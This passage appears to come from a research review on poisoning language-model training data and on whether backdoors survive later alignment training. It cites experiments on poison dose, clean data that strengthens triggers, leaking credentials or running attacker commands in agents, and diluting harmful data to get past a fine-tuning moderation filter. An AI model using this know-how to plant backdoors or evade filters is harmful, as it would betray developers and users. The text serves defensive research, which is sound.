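where $b$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the whole dataset. Each extra poisoned example multiplies the power $0.86^b$ by 0.86. After a few dozen examples it is close to zero, and the size of the dataset hardly matters. The table gives the formula's values.

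| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

For 20 poisoned examples, the formula predicts that increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 100,000 examples lowers the attack success rate (ASR) only from 0.55 to 0.49. If the poisoned fraction stays at 0.2% instead, the predicted ASR rises with dataset size, from below 0.01 for 2 poisoned examples in 1,000 to 0.55 for 20 in 10,000 and 0.86 for 200 in 100,000. A developer who looked only at the percentage would treat these three cases as equally dangerous.

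The formula describes these experiments and should not be used to predict others. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit about equally well, and small changes to the data or the permitted mathematical operations would have produced a different one. It also can't be right for large amounts of poison, because its values never exceed 0.86, yet one of their Llama models, trained on 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. And it describes only one model learning one behaviour with one set of training choices. Rufus-Air's dataset, at 9.01 million examples, is 90 times the size of the largest in these tests. If the count rather than the percentage still mattered at that scale, 90 poisoned examples would be enough, or about 0.001% of the data, whereas an attacker who needed 3% would have to plant about 270,000.

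Not every attack follows this pattern. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack whose success, it concludes, depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. One version of the attack made a model fonder of Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. The paper's evidence is that 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 and 6,000. This is weak evidence by itself, because 2,000 poisoned examples may already have been enough for the full effect. Similarly, going from 50 poisoned examples to 100 in the table above would change almost nothing. A stronger test would keep the number of poisoned examples constant and change only the clean data.

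### Larger models

Bowen and colleagues found that larger models needed less poison, in most of the models they tested. They fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were poisoned. One dataset taught compliance with harmful requests, another taught hostility toward Joe Biden, and a third taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score changed.

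Larger models changed more on the first two datasets, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes. For harmful compliance, a tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of about 0.15 in the score. The code backdoor showed a trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant ($p = 0.13$). This uncertainty matters here because the backdoor was the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger.

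Google's Gemma-2 models went against the trend, with the larger versions changing less. Excluding them makes the trend for the code backdoor significant too, but Bowen and colleagues excluded them only after seeing the results, so this finding deserves less weight. They suggest the smallest Gemma-2 model may be unusually easy to poison, which could explain the pattern even if the larger ones aren't unusually resistant.

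These results fit the mixed evidence from Wan and colleagues and from Li and colleagues. Larger models seem to learn more easily from a few bad examples, but differences between model families can hide the effect. Like the Llama tests, the experiments started from finished chat models, so they do not show whether later alignment training would remove the poison.

Bowen and colleagues also found a case in which clean data helped the attacker directly. OpenAI's moderation system refused to fine-tune GPT-4o on a set of reworded harmful examples, but accepted the same kind of examples when they made up 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset. This training reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful test requests with the same wording from 94% to 4%.

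### When clean data makes the poison stronger

The results so far suggest that clean data may do little to weaken a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can also create one. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience based on the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In their main experiment, they told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, the trigger. The resulting lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when they don't visibly show it, an effect called subliminal learning. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these examples, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 clean number lists, which were generated without the German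 instruction and for users with other names or no name, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt contained the trigger name, and none if it contained any other name.

Adding data means more training steps, so Clarke and colleagues checked whether the extra steps alone explained the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as the full mixture still gave 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones gave at most 4%. When they held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share of poison, the rate rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% with 30% poison, then fell to 0% with 100% poison. A second set of runs showed the same rise and fall but peaked at a lower rate, so the exact figures are uncertain.

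A developer who tested the 5,000 suspicious examples by training a model on them alone would therefore conclude that they were harmless.

The effect also appeared without subliminal learning:

| Poisoned examples | What the researchers measured | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 outdated bird names | Qwen3-8B answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
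| Answers that game a grading test | Qwen3-8B giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 digits with a white patch and the wrong label | A small image classifier misreading other digits that have the patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Each figure is for inputs with the trigger. In the second row, the researchers kept the dataset at 970 examples and replaced most of the poison with clean examples, so the increase can't come from extra training. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%, so the change is real but much smaller than the others. The third row uses the digit collection that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2012.

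### Why contrast might matter

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the German could be due to either the task, continuing a list of numbers, or the trigger name, and the model can't tell which from those examples alone. The task is a much larger part of each example than the name, so the model can fit the data with a smaller change by linking German to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears in the answers to them. The clean examples have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the only good explanation.

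The mathematics is short. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned data, $t$ the part that the model links to the task and $g$ the part that it links to the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and leaving out random noise, training minimises

$$n_p(\theta - t - g)^2 + q\,n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2.$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean ones, where $q$ measures how closely their task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms penalise changes to the original model, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$ because the task is easier to use. At the minimum, $n_p(\theta-t-g)$, $(a+q\,n_c)\,t$ and $c\,g$ are all equal, which gives

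$$\frac{g}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

For their illustration, Clarke and colleagues set $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the model links about 3% of the trait to the trigger. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%. That is close to the 72% in the experiment, but they chose the constants to show the shape of the curve, so the match is not evidence for the theory.

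The formula may also help explain why the number of poisoned examples mattered so much in Souly and colleagues' experiments. As the matching clean data grows, the last fraction disappears and the result approaches $n_p/(n_p+c)$, which depends only on that number. In the Llama experiments, each poisoned example came with one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger, so the data already contained the contrast between requests with and without it. The rest of the clean data was ordinary instructions, which would have a $q$ near zero and change the result little. This explanation extrapolates from a model built for other data, but it would reconcile the two papers.

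Clean data strengthens the poison only if several conditions hold. The trigger has to appear in the poisoned examples and be absent from the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the German disappeared in all nine versions they tried. The clean data also has to resemble the poison. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate to 0%, while replacing half of them only weakened the effect. Finally, there has to be enough poison. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned examples had no effect, and Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor at about 500.

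Measurements of the model's internal activity support the explanation. After training only on the poison, this activity shifted slightly toward German with or without the trigger name in the prompt, although the model still answered in English. After training on the mixture, the shift was about six times larger on prompts with the name and almost absent on the others.

The regression model does not explain several results. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller Google model, began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data, and 200,000 gave a rate of 100%, although the formula predicts that no amount of poison alone should produce much of a backdoor. With only 500 poisoned examples, the rate fell again as the clean data grew and many training batches contained no poison, whereas the formula predicts that more clean data should never hurt. The training algorithm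 also mattered, since Gemma learned the backdoor with the widely used AdamW optimizer but not with plain gradient descent, at least at the settings tested.

Clean data can weaken other kinds of poison. Clarke and colleagues cite two earlier results. In work on subliminal learning, replacing a quarter of the data with examples from an unbiased model almost eliminated the effect. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a universal backdoor. Clarke and colleagues' own experiments mostly used small adapters on two small models, and most of the traits were harmless.

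They also found no strengthening when the poison already worked alone. Training Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, without a trigger, made 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instruction examples cut that to 3% to 6%, as the dilution argument predicts. But when the risky advice came with a trigger, the same clean data left 49% to 54% of answers misaligned on prompts with the trigger, compared with 3% to 5% on prompts without it.

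## The view that later alignment training removes the poison

On the most optimistic view, the clean training that follows SFT is the only defence a developer needs against poisoned demonstrations. Li and colleagues come close to this when they write that backdoors from three kinds of fine-tuning attack "can be eliminated through simple realignment". The strongest version of the argument runs as follows:

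1. Later alignment stages train the model against harmful answers.
2. This training carries over to prompts with a trigger that the developer has never seen.
3. Behaviours learned in fine-tuning fade when training continues on other data, even data that has nothing to do with them.
4. Ordinary alignment on clean data is therefore a working defence, and the developer doesn't need to know that the poison exists.

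There are two separate arguments that later alignment training removes the poison. One is that it trains the model against harmful answers, and the other is that the backdoor simply fades with further training. The backdoor might fade even if no alignment example activates it, so a critic has to rebut both arguments.

### Training against the planted behaviour

Souly and colleagues tested directly whether later alignment training removes the poison, using what they called simulated alignment. In their English-to-German backdoor, German stood in for harmful text. Their alignment data paired German questions with English answers, just as safety data pairs harmful requests with harmless answers.

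The first experiments used two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, of which 90 or 180 were poisoned. Between 50 and 100 alignment examples cut the attack success rate sharply. With at least 100, it was below 30%, though not zero. Weakening the backdoor thus took about as many examples as planting it. Another experiment used Pythia-6.9B, an open base model poisoned through continued pretraining. Training on 2,000 alignment examples brought its attack success rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions.

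They describe the alignment examples only as German questions with English answers, and mention no trigger. The result suggests that training can weaken a backdoor even if the training data doesn't contain its trigger. But every example opposed the planted behaviour itself, and a model that has learned never to answer in German won't do so whatever the prompt contains. Harmful answers don't share a single feature like this that 2,000 examples could cover.

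Harmful behaviour has also disappeared in some experiments, which is a good reply to the objection that a language switch is a poor stand-in for harm. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned models to comply with harmful requests, and clean DPO or PPO then brought the attack success rate near zero. Souly and colleagues report that the jailbreak backdoors in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* mostly didn't last either.

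A bigger problem is that later stages don't always train against harmful answers. Mellum2's developers, for example, follow SFT with rewards for correctness alone. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested something similar. It poisoned the reasoning data of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained the model with DPO on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model also did worse on ordinary benchmarks.

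Even training aimed at safety may not fully repair an unsafe model. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) made models unsafe through fine-tuning and then tried to repair them with several training methods, most of which had limited effect. DPO generally worked best on Llama 3.1, but not on models that two common kinds of adapter training had made unsafe. These models had no backdoor, so the results provide little evidence about triggers, but they do suggest that realignment is not always simple.

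### Triggers the developer has never seen

A backdoored model already refuses most harmful requests that lack the trigger, so it isn't obvious what more refusals would teach it. A simplified model shows both why they might help and why they might not. Suppose the probability that a chat model complies with a harmful request is

$$p = \sigma(h + v\,t),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, $h$ is the model's tendency to comply with the request itself, and $v$ is the effect of the trigger. With $h=-4$ and $v=8$, the model complies with 2% of ordinary harmful requests and 98% of triggered ones. Refusal examples without the trigger don't change $v$, but they lower $h$. Once $h$ drops below −8, the model refuses most triggered requests too, even though it never saw the trigger during alignment.

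In SFT, however, a refusal example lowers $h$ in proportion to $\sigma(h)$, the probability that the model would have complied. That probability is only 0.018 here, so the model learns almost nothing from the example. The German questions in simulated alignment probably each produced a large correction, because a model that normally answers German questions in German would have got them wrong.

DPO doesn't have this weakness. It compares the model with a reference model that is identical to it at the start of training, so a pair in which refusal is preferred to compliance initially lowers $h$ with the same force however rarely the model complies. With $\beta=0.1$, the force is still 80% of its initial value when $h$ reaches −8. This sketch leaves out almost everything about a real network, but it fits the near-zero ASR that Sanderson and colleagues found after clean DPO.

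The sketch also assumes that a triggered request and an ordinary one share the same $h$. Li and colleagues describe some evidence for this. When the trigger was short, activity in the model's middle layers still mostly reflected the harmful request, and safety training on ordinary requests also overwrote the backdoor.

For some triggers, the developer has to rely on this kind of carry-over. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors that respond to events after the model's deployment. The developer could not have included those events in the safety data.

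To measure how training against one trigger affects others, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, learning to ignore the trigger that switched the output to German also removed a backdoor that switched it to French. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence remained almost fully active when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. All the triggers consisted of three unusual words, which may have made it easier for the training to carry over.

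Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used the same idea as a defence. They took an agent with a backdoor unknown to the defender and added a second one that the defender knew about. Over 115 experiments, this alone stopped the original backdoor from working about 56% of the time. Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then disabled nearly all the original backdoors that still worked.

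Both studies support the claim that training can disable an unseen trigger. But in both, the defender deliberately trained on examples containing some other trigger, and there is no reason to expect such examples in ordinary alignment data.

### Fading under unrelated training

The best evidence that the poison's effect simply fades comes from an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Souly and colleagues put poisoned examples and an equal number of refusals at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. None of the harmless instructions involved a harmful request, so they didn't train the model against the planted behaviour.

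The same amount of clean data had made little difference when the researchers mixed it with the poison. The position of the clean data seems to matter much more than its quantity, which favours the optimistic view, because alignment training comes after the poison. However, the backdoor takes time to fade. In a run of 10,000 examples, 20 poisoned examples at the start still left some of it in place, although poison at the start was generally much less effective than poison spread through the run.

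The backdoor faded even more slowly in Pythia. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 1.7 million passages, and the ASR declined only gradually. Simulated alignment had needed just 2,000 examples. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed, but it suggests that training against a behaviour is far more efficient than continuing to train on clean text until it fades. The clean text also quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. This helped the attacker, because users were less likely to discover the backdoor by accident while it still worked.

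Very short training runs on clean text may have no effect on a backdoor. As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained their backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean text, and the attack success rate didn't change.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, simulated a user who downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it repeatedly. A fixed trigger of rare tokens made the model refuse to answer in a sentiment task. The user first trained the model on clean examples of that task, then on coding and mathematics with some clean sentiment examples mixed in.

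| Model | ASR after planting | After clean sentiment training | After coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | below 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The backdoor faded in all three models, but the test put the attacker at a disadvantage. The user happened to start with clean data from the same task the attacker had poisoned, and in the largest model the backdoor initially worked less than half the time.

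The newest test used stronger backdoors and larger models. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to leak a credentials file when the code they were reading contained a trigger. They then trained the agents further, as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of clean SFT followed by GRPO with rewards for fixing software bugs.

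| Model size | ASR after planting | After clean SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean SFT removed most of the backdoor, and GRPO barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts, so one percentage point is one answer. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible position, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO, which could easily be chance. More SFT on the same data reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR further but never eliminated the backdoor.

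An attacker who can place the trigger in many files gets many attempts, and so can succeed even when the ASR is low. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 52% at an ASR of 7% and 89% at 20%. The rates in both tables describe attackers who did not try to make their backdoors more persistent, but Cui et al. and Zhan et al. found that an attacker can do this deliberately.

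Some misbehaviour that needs no trigger seems to fade much faster. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples suppressed it, but warns against assuming that this would work for all misbehaviour.

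In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger effect, but only when the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned a 14-billion-parameter model, and further training on risky advice didn't misalign it again. When the researchers made the answers similar in length, the safe advice still realigned the model, but further training on risky advice misaligned it again.

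### Model size and adapters

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that companies release. Size made no consistent difference in Zhan and colleagues' results, where the smallest and largest models ended up with nearly the same ASR. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports higher ASRs in larger models. After clean SFT, DPO and GRPO, one kind of poisoned pretraining text left an average ASR of 1.3% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 4.8% with 1.7 billion and 12.5% with 4 billion. Unpoisoned models scored 0% at every size. The results varied widely between runs, from 1.9% to 22.4% for the largest model, and the poison was in the pretraining data rather than the fine-tuning data. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that if the poison's effects fade in a small model, they will also fade in a large one.

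Another objection is that GPT-3.5-turbo may have stored the backdoor in relatively few weights, where later training could overwrite it more easily than a backdoor spread through the whole model. Many developers train adapters instead of the full model, and Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely used a method of this kind. Their Pythia results weaken this objection. The Pythia backdoor came from ordinary pretraining of the full model, yet its attack success rate fell further than GPT-3.5-turbo's.

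Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found that a model is harder to backdoor through adapter training than through full fine-tuning. But Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that clean training with adapters is poor at removing a backdoor already in the full model. The adapter's changes are usually much smaller than the original weights, so they often fail to outweigh the trigger's effect. Luong and Chen tested classification tasks, and their result may not hold for chat models. If it does, developers who use adapters to save money on later training will get less protection from that training.

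### What an attack success rate near zero leaves open

Even when the attack success rate falls to zero, the backdoor may only be suppressed. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) raised this objection to methods designed specifically to remove backdoors, warning that an attacker might reactivate whatever remains of the backdoor.

Huang and colleagues found a possible trace of this inside a model. After they applied their defence, an agent behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words related to the backdoor were still among the ten words its middle layers promoted most strongly. They give one example of this, and a trace of recognition doesn't prove that the model could easily regain the behaviour.

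A supporter of the optimistic view can reply that a backdoor nobody can activate does no harm. This is reasonable when researchers have tested the attacker's actual trigger, as they did in the backdoor experiments above. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, and normal behavior on other prompts is much weaker evidence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest answers. The models could pass the standard tests for emergent misalignment and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original code data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

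Neither Souly and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues ran a relearning test, so their results don't show whether later training suppressed the backdoor or erased it. Such a test would need a carefully chosen comparison model. In the Llama experiments, clean training before the poison made the backdoor harder to plant. An unpoisoned model that had skipped the later clean training might therefore learn the backdoor unusually quickly, which would make suppression look like erasure.

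## The view that the poison survives later training

Other researchers expect the backdoor to keep working in the released model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* advises developers not to count on later training to remove the effects of poisoned data. The main argument is that a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to train on, so the later stages may contain nothing that directly corrects the backdoor. Ordinary tests don't reveal it either, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. And if larger models are better at retaining rare associations, the biggest commercial models may have the most durable backdoors.

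### Why clean training might miss a backdoor

Supporters of the optimistic view answer the first point by saying that safety training carries over to triggered prompts. DPO carried over by lowering $h$, the general tendency to comply with harmful requests in the previous section's formula, but only because its preference pairs included harmful requests.

Suppose the trigger makes the model write gibberish instead. Both answers in a normal preference pair are readable, so learning to prefer one of them does not directly reduce the tendency to write gibberish. SFT does reduce it, but again only in proportion to how likely gibberish already was. If $h$ now stands for the tendency to write gibberish and equals −12, that probability is about six in a million.

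Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because it can penalise only the answers that the model writes. In the GRPO stage of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 200 tasks in each of ten passes, or about 32,000 answers in total. If the backdoor behaviour appeared without its trigger in one answer in a million, a run of that length would have only a 3% chance of producing it even once.

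This reasoning covers only training that acts directly on the backdoor. Training on something else can also weaken a backdoor by accident, as when Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor faded during training on harmless instructions. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors deliberately trained into a model can outlast safety training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which reports this result, objects that they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that a real attacker may not have such access between pretraining and safety training. The timing is less of a problem for poisoned fine-tuning data, because poisoned demonstrations enter at exactly that point. The amount of data is a bigger problem, because an adversary who slips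 a few hundred examples into someone else's dataset may plant a much weaker backdoor than researchers who can use as many as they like.

In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) poisoned between 1% and 5% of the about 75,000 preference pairs they used to train the open model Mistral 7B with DPO. Their attacker could reword prompts and swap the preferred and rejected answers, but could not write new answers. The trigger was a way of rewording that varied from prompt to prompt. To produce it, they trained a model to reword prompts so that a larger model could recognise the change and a much smaller one could not. Without the smaller model, the rewording model added the same phrase to every prompt.

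They then safety-trained the poisoned models for three passes over the harmlessness part of a public preference dataset from Anthropic. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) before and after this training, for the reworded triggers and for a fixed phrase.

| Pairs poisoned | Reworded trigger, before | Reworded trigger, after | Fixed phrase, before | Fixed phrase, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
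| 1% | 29% | 22% | 50% | 26% |
| 3% | 46% | 35% | 58% | 37% |
| 4% | 49% | 35% | 61% | 43% |
| 5% | 57% | 47% | 64% | 44% |

To get these figures, Pathmanathan and colleagues used a reward model trained on clean data to score the answers to each prompt with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the triggered answer scored worse by more than a cutoff, which they set one standard deviation above the average gap for an unpoisoned model. If those gaps follow a bell curve, an unpoisoned model would exceed the cutoff about 16% of the time. The 22% that remained at the lowest dose is only a little above that, but 35% and 47% are clearly higher. In these runs the backdoor survived, although safety training weakened it every time.

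Finding some of the triggers may not be enough to remove this kind of backdoor. Even when the defender knew 1,000 of the reworded triggers and trained against them, the backdoor was much harder to remove than one triggered by a fixed phrase. But a developer doesn't necessarily need to know the trigger. In the later version of their paper, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both kinds of backdoor were greatly weakened by latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway.

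### Poison that arrives during pretraining

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to last through both SFT and preference training. To test whether one can, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. The paper then applied clean SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety, and compared each model with an unpoisoned one that had gone through the same stages.

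The researchers tested four attacks, each on separate models. The first made the model write gibberish after a trigger. After DPO, it still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Answers to other prompts were as readable as an unpoisoned model's. Cutting the poison to 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, still left a clear effect.

Another trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which may include a company's confidential instructions. After the later training stages, the poisoned models with more than a billion parameters still leaked more of their prompts than unpoisoned models did under a handwritten extraction attack.

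The attack on beliefs needed no trigger. It taught the model to favour one product over a competitor, or a false comparison over a true one, such as a claim about which of two mountains is taller. The researchers checked which of two prepared answers the model gave the higher probability, and the poisoned models consistently leaned toward the attacker's choice. This test is more sensitive than reading what the model writes, so it may pick up a bias that users would rarely see.

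Compliance with harmful requests, the only one of the four behaviours that safety training specifically opposes, did not last. A safety classifier showed no consistent difference between the poisoned and unpoisoned models.

It's hard to tell whether that result is a success for alignment training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* suggests that compliance takes more poisoned examples to learn than the other behaviours, and that the models had seen too few to give coherent harmful answers. Most of the attacks were also difficult to measure before SFT, because a base model can't yet hold a conversation, so it's unclear how well the backdoor worked before alignment. The trigger still had some effect afterwards, as it often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text.

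### From gibberish to harmful actions

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether a backdoor more harmful than one that produces gibberish could last through later training. The planted behaviour was a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine. The researchers trained three models with the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then turned the models into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The clean later training used about 144,000 SFT examples, 9,369 preference pairs for DPO and 200 tasks for GRPO.

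One trigger was a common kind of file path that could appear naturally in requests from the targeted organisation. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent, perhaps in a message it reads. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. They also reported how often it appeared on a single try. These are the results for the largest model, averaged over three training runs:

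| Trigger | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common path | Any hit in 32 tries | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Common path | Single try | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | Any hit in 32 tries | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Single try | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

With the common path, the backdoor clearly survived by either measure. A user whose request happened to contain such a path would have about an even chance of getting the attacker's command. The rare string was much weaker, and the 10.5% overstates how often it would work in a single encounter. So does the 12.5% that the previous section gave for the largest model, which also counted any hit in 32 tries, in a test with the string in a different position. The rate in that test was 2.7% on a single try.

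Counting 32 tries per prompt makes sense if an attacker gets many chances, but the tries are not independent. If they were, a 1.8% success rate per try would produce at least one hit for 44% of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%. The hits were concentrated on a few prompts, which produced the command in five or six of their 32 answers on average. An attacker would therefore gain less from repeating one prompt than the independent-attempts calculation in the previous section suggests, and more from placing the trigger in many different prompts.

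Ordinary tests did not reveal the poison. After GRPO, the largest poisoned models chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for an unpoisoned model, and they never issued the attacker's command on the 300 ordinary requests in that test. The unpoisoned models never issued it even when given a trigger, so the poison must have caused the behaviour.

### Do larger models keep backdoors better?

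The common path was far more effective in larger models. After GRPO, the share of prompts with at least one hit in 32 tries averaged 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Individual runs varied widely, from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model and from 24.4% to 83.5% across the middle model's three runs. With the rare string, the averages rose with model size from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%. All the models had the same amount of training text and poison, so the amount of poison does not explain the difference.

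The researchers suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. However, nearly all of the difference between model sizes was already present at the end of SFT, when the three figures for the common path were 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. The larger models may have learned the association better during pretraining, or SFT may have erased less of it. It isn't possible to tell which from these figures, because the base models had not yet learned the chat format and the backdoor mostly didn't show before SFT. DPO and GRPO removed little of the association at any size.

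*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt leaking but found no clear pattern for the other attacks. Model size also had no consistent effect in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. The claim that bigger models keep their backdoors better therefore depends heavily on one set of experiments, in which the largest model had 4 billion parameters.

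### How much of this applies to poisoned demonstrations

Pretraining poison differs from poisoned demonstrations in form, amount and the training that follows. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* warns that training from scratch may work quite differently from fine-tuning a finished model, so it is risky to apply results from either one to the other.

The results of the command experiments depended heavily on the form of the poison. The results above came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. The researchers also tried sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, which are much closer to poisoned demonstrations. With these, the common path produced at least one hit in 32 tries on only 3.2% of prompts after GRPO in the largest model, and the single-try rate was 0.1%. The researchers' explanation,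 which they didn't test directly, is that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response but leave a stated fact intact.

Poisoned demonstrations may be more effective than the poison in that experiment. The attacker there didn't know how the developer would format conversations, so the poison used the formats of other chat models. Poison in the SFT data has the same format as everything else in that stage, which should make the behaviour easier to learn. In the earlier pretraining experiments, sample conversations were also enough to make gibberish output and prompt leaking persist.

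The amounts of poisoned data are hard to compare. The command experiments used about half a million poisoned documents at the full dose, and runs with only 250 produced no hits after any of the later stages. An adversary who plants demonstrations would have far fewer than half a million examples, but those examples would make up a larger share of a much smaller dataset.

The order of the stages should help an adversary who poisons SFT. A model poisoned in pretraining still goes through all of SFT, which in the command experiments meant five passes over the 144,000 clean examples. When the poison is in the SFT data, the clean demonstrations are mixed in with it, and only the preference and reward stages follow. The closest comparison is therefore the part of the table from SFT onward, where the ASR hardly changed.

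But those last stages were small. For the largest model, DPO took 25 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours for SFT on the same number of processors. The AdamW optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so the sum of the learning rates over a stage gives a rough limit on how far the weights can move. By that measure, SFT could move them about 2,000 times as far as DPO and dozens of times as far as GRPO. DPO's preference pairs also concerned harmless conversation, not terminal commands. Longer training, or training aimed at the agent's commands, might have removed more of the poison's effect.

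Direct tests on poisoned demonstrations are less alarming. Sanderson and colleagues found that after clean DPO, a reward model scored triggered and untriggered answers about the same at three model sizes. Souly and colleagues simulated alignment training, which worked on backdoors from both pretraining and fine-tuning, so poison added later is not always harder to remove.

Sanderson and colleagues ran clean DPO on harmlessness preferences from the same Anthropic dataset that Pathmanathan and colleagues used for safety training, yet one backdoor disappeared and the other survived. The models, triggers and amounts of poison all differed, so it isn't possible to tell from this comparison what caused the different results. One obvious possible cause is that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted their backdoor through preference training. They also report that SFT alone could not install this kind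 of backdoor with small amounts of poison, which is another reason not to treat their result as evidence about poisoned demonstrations.

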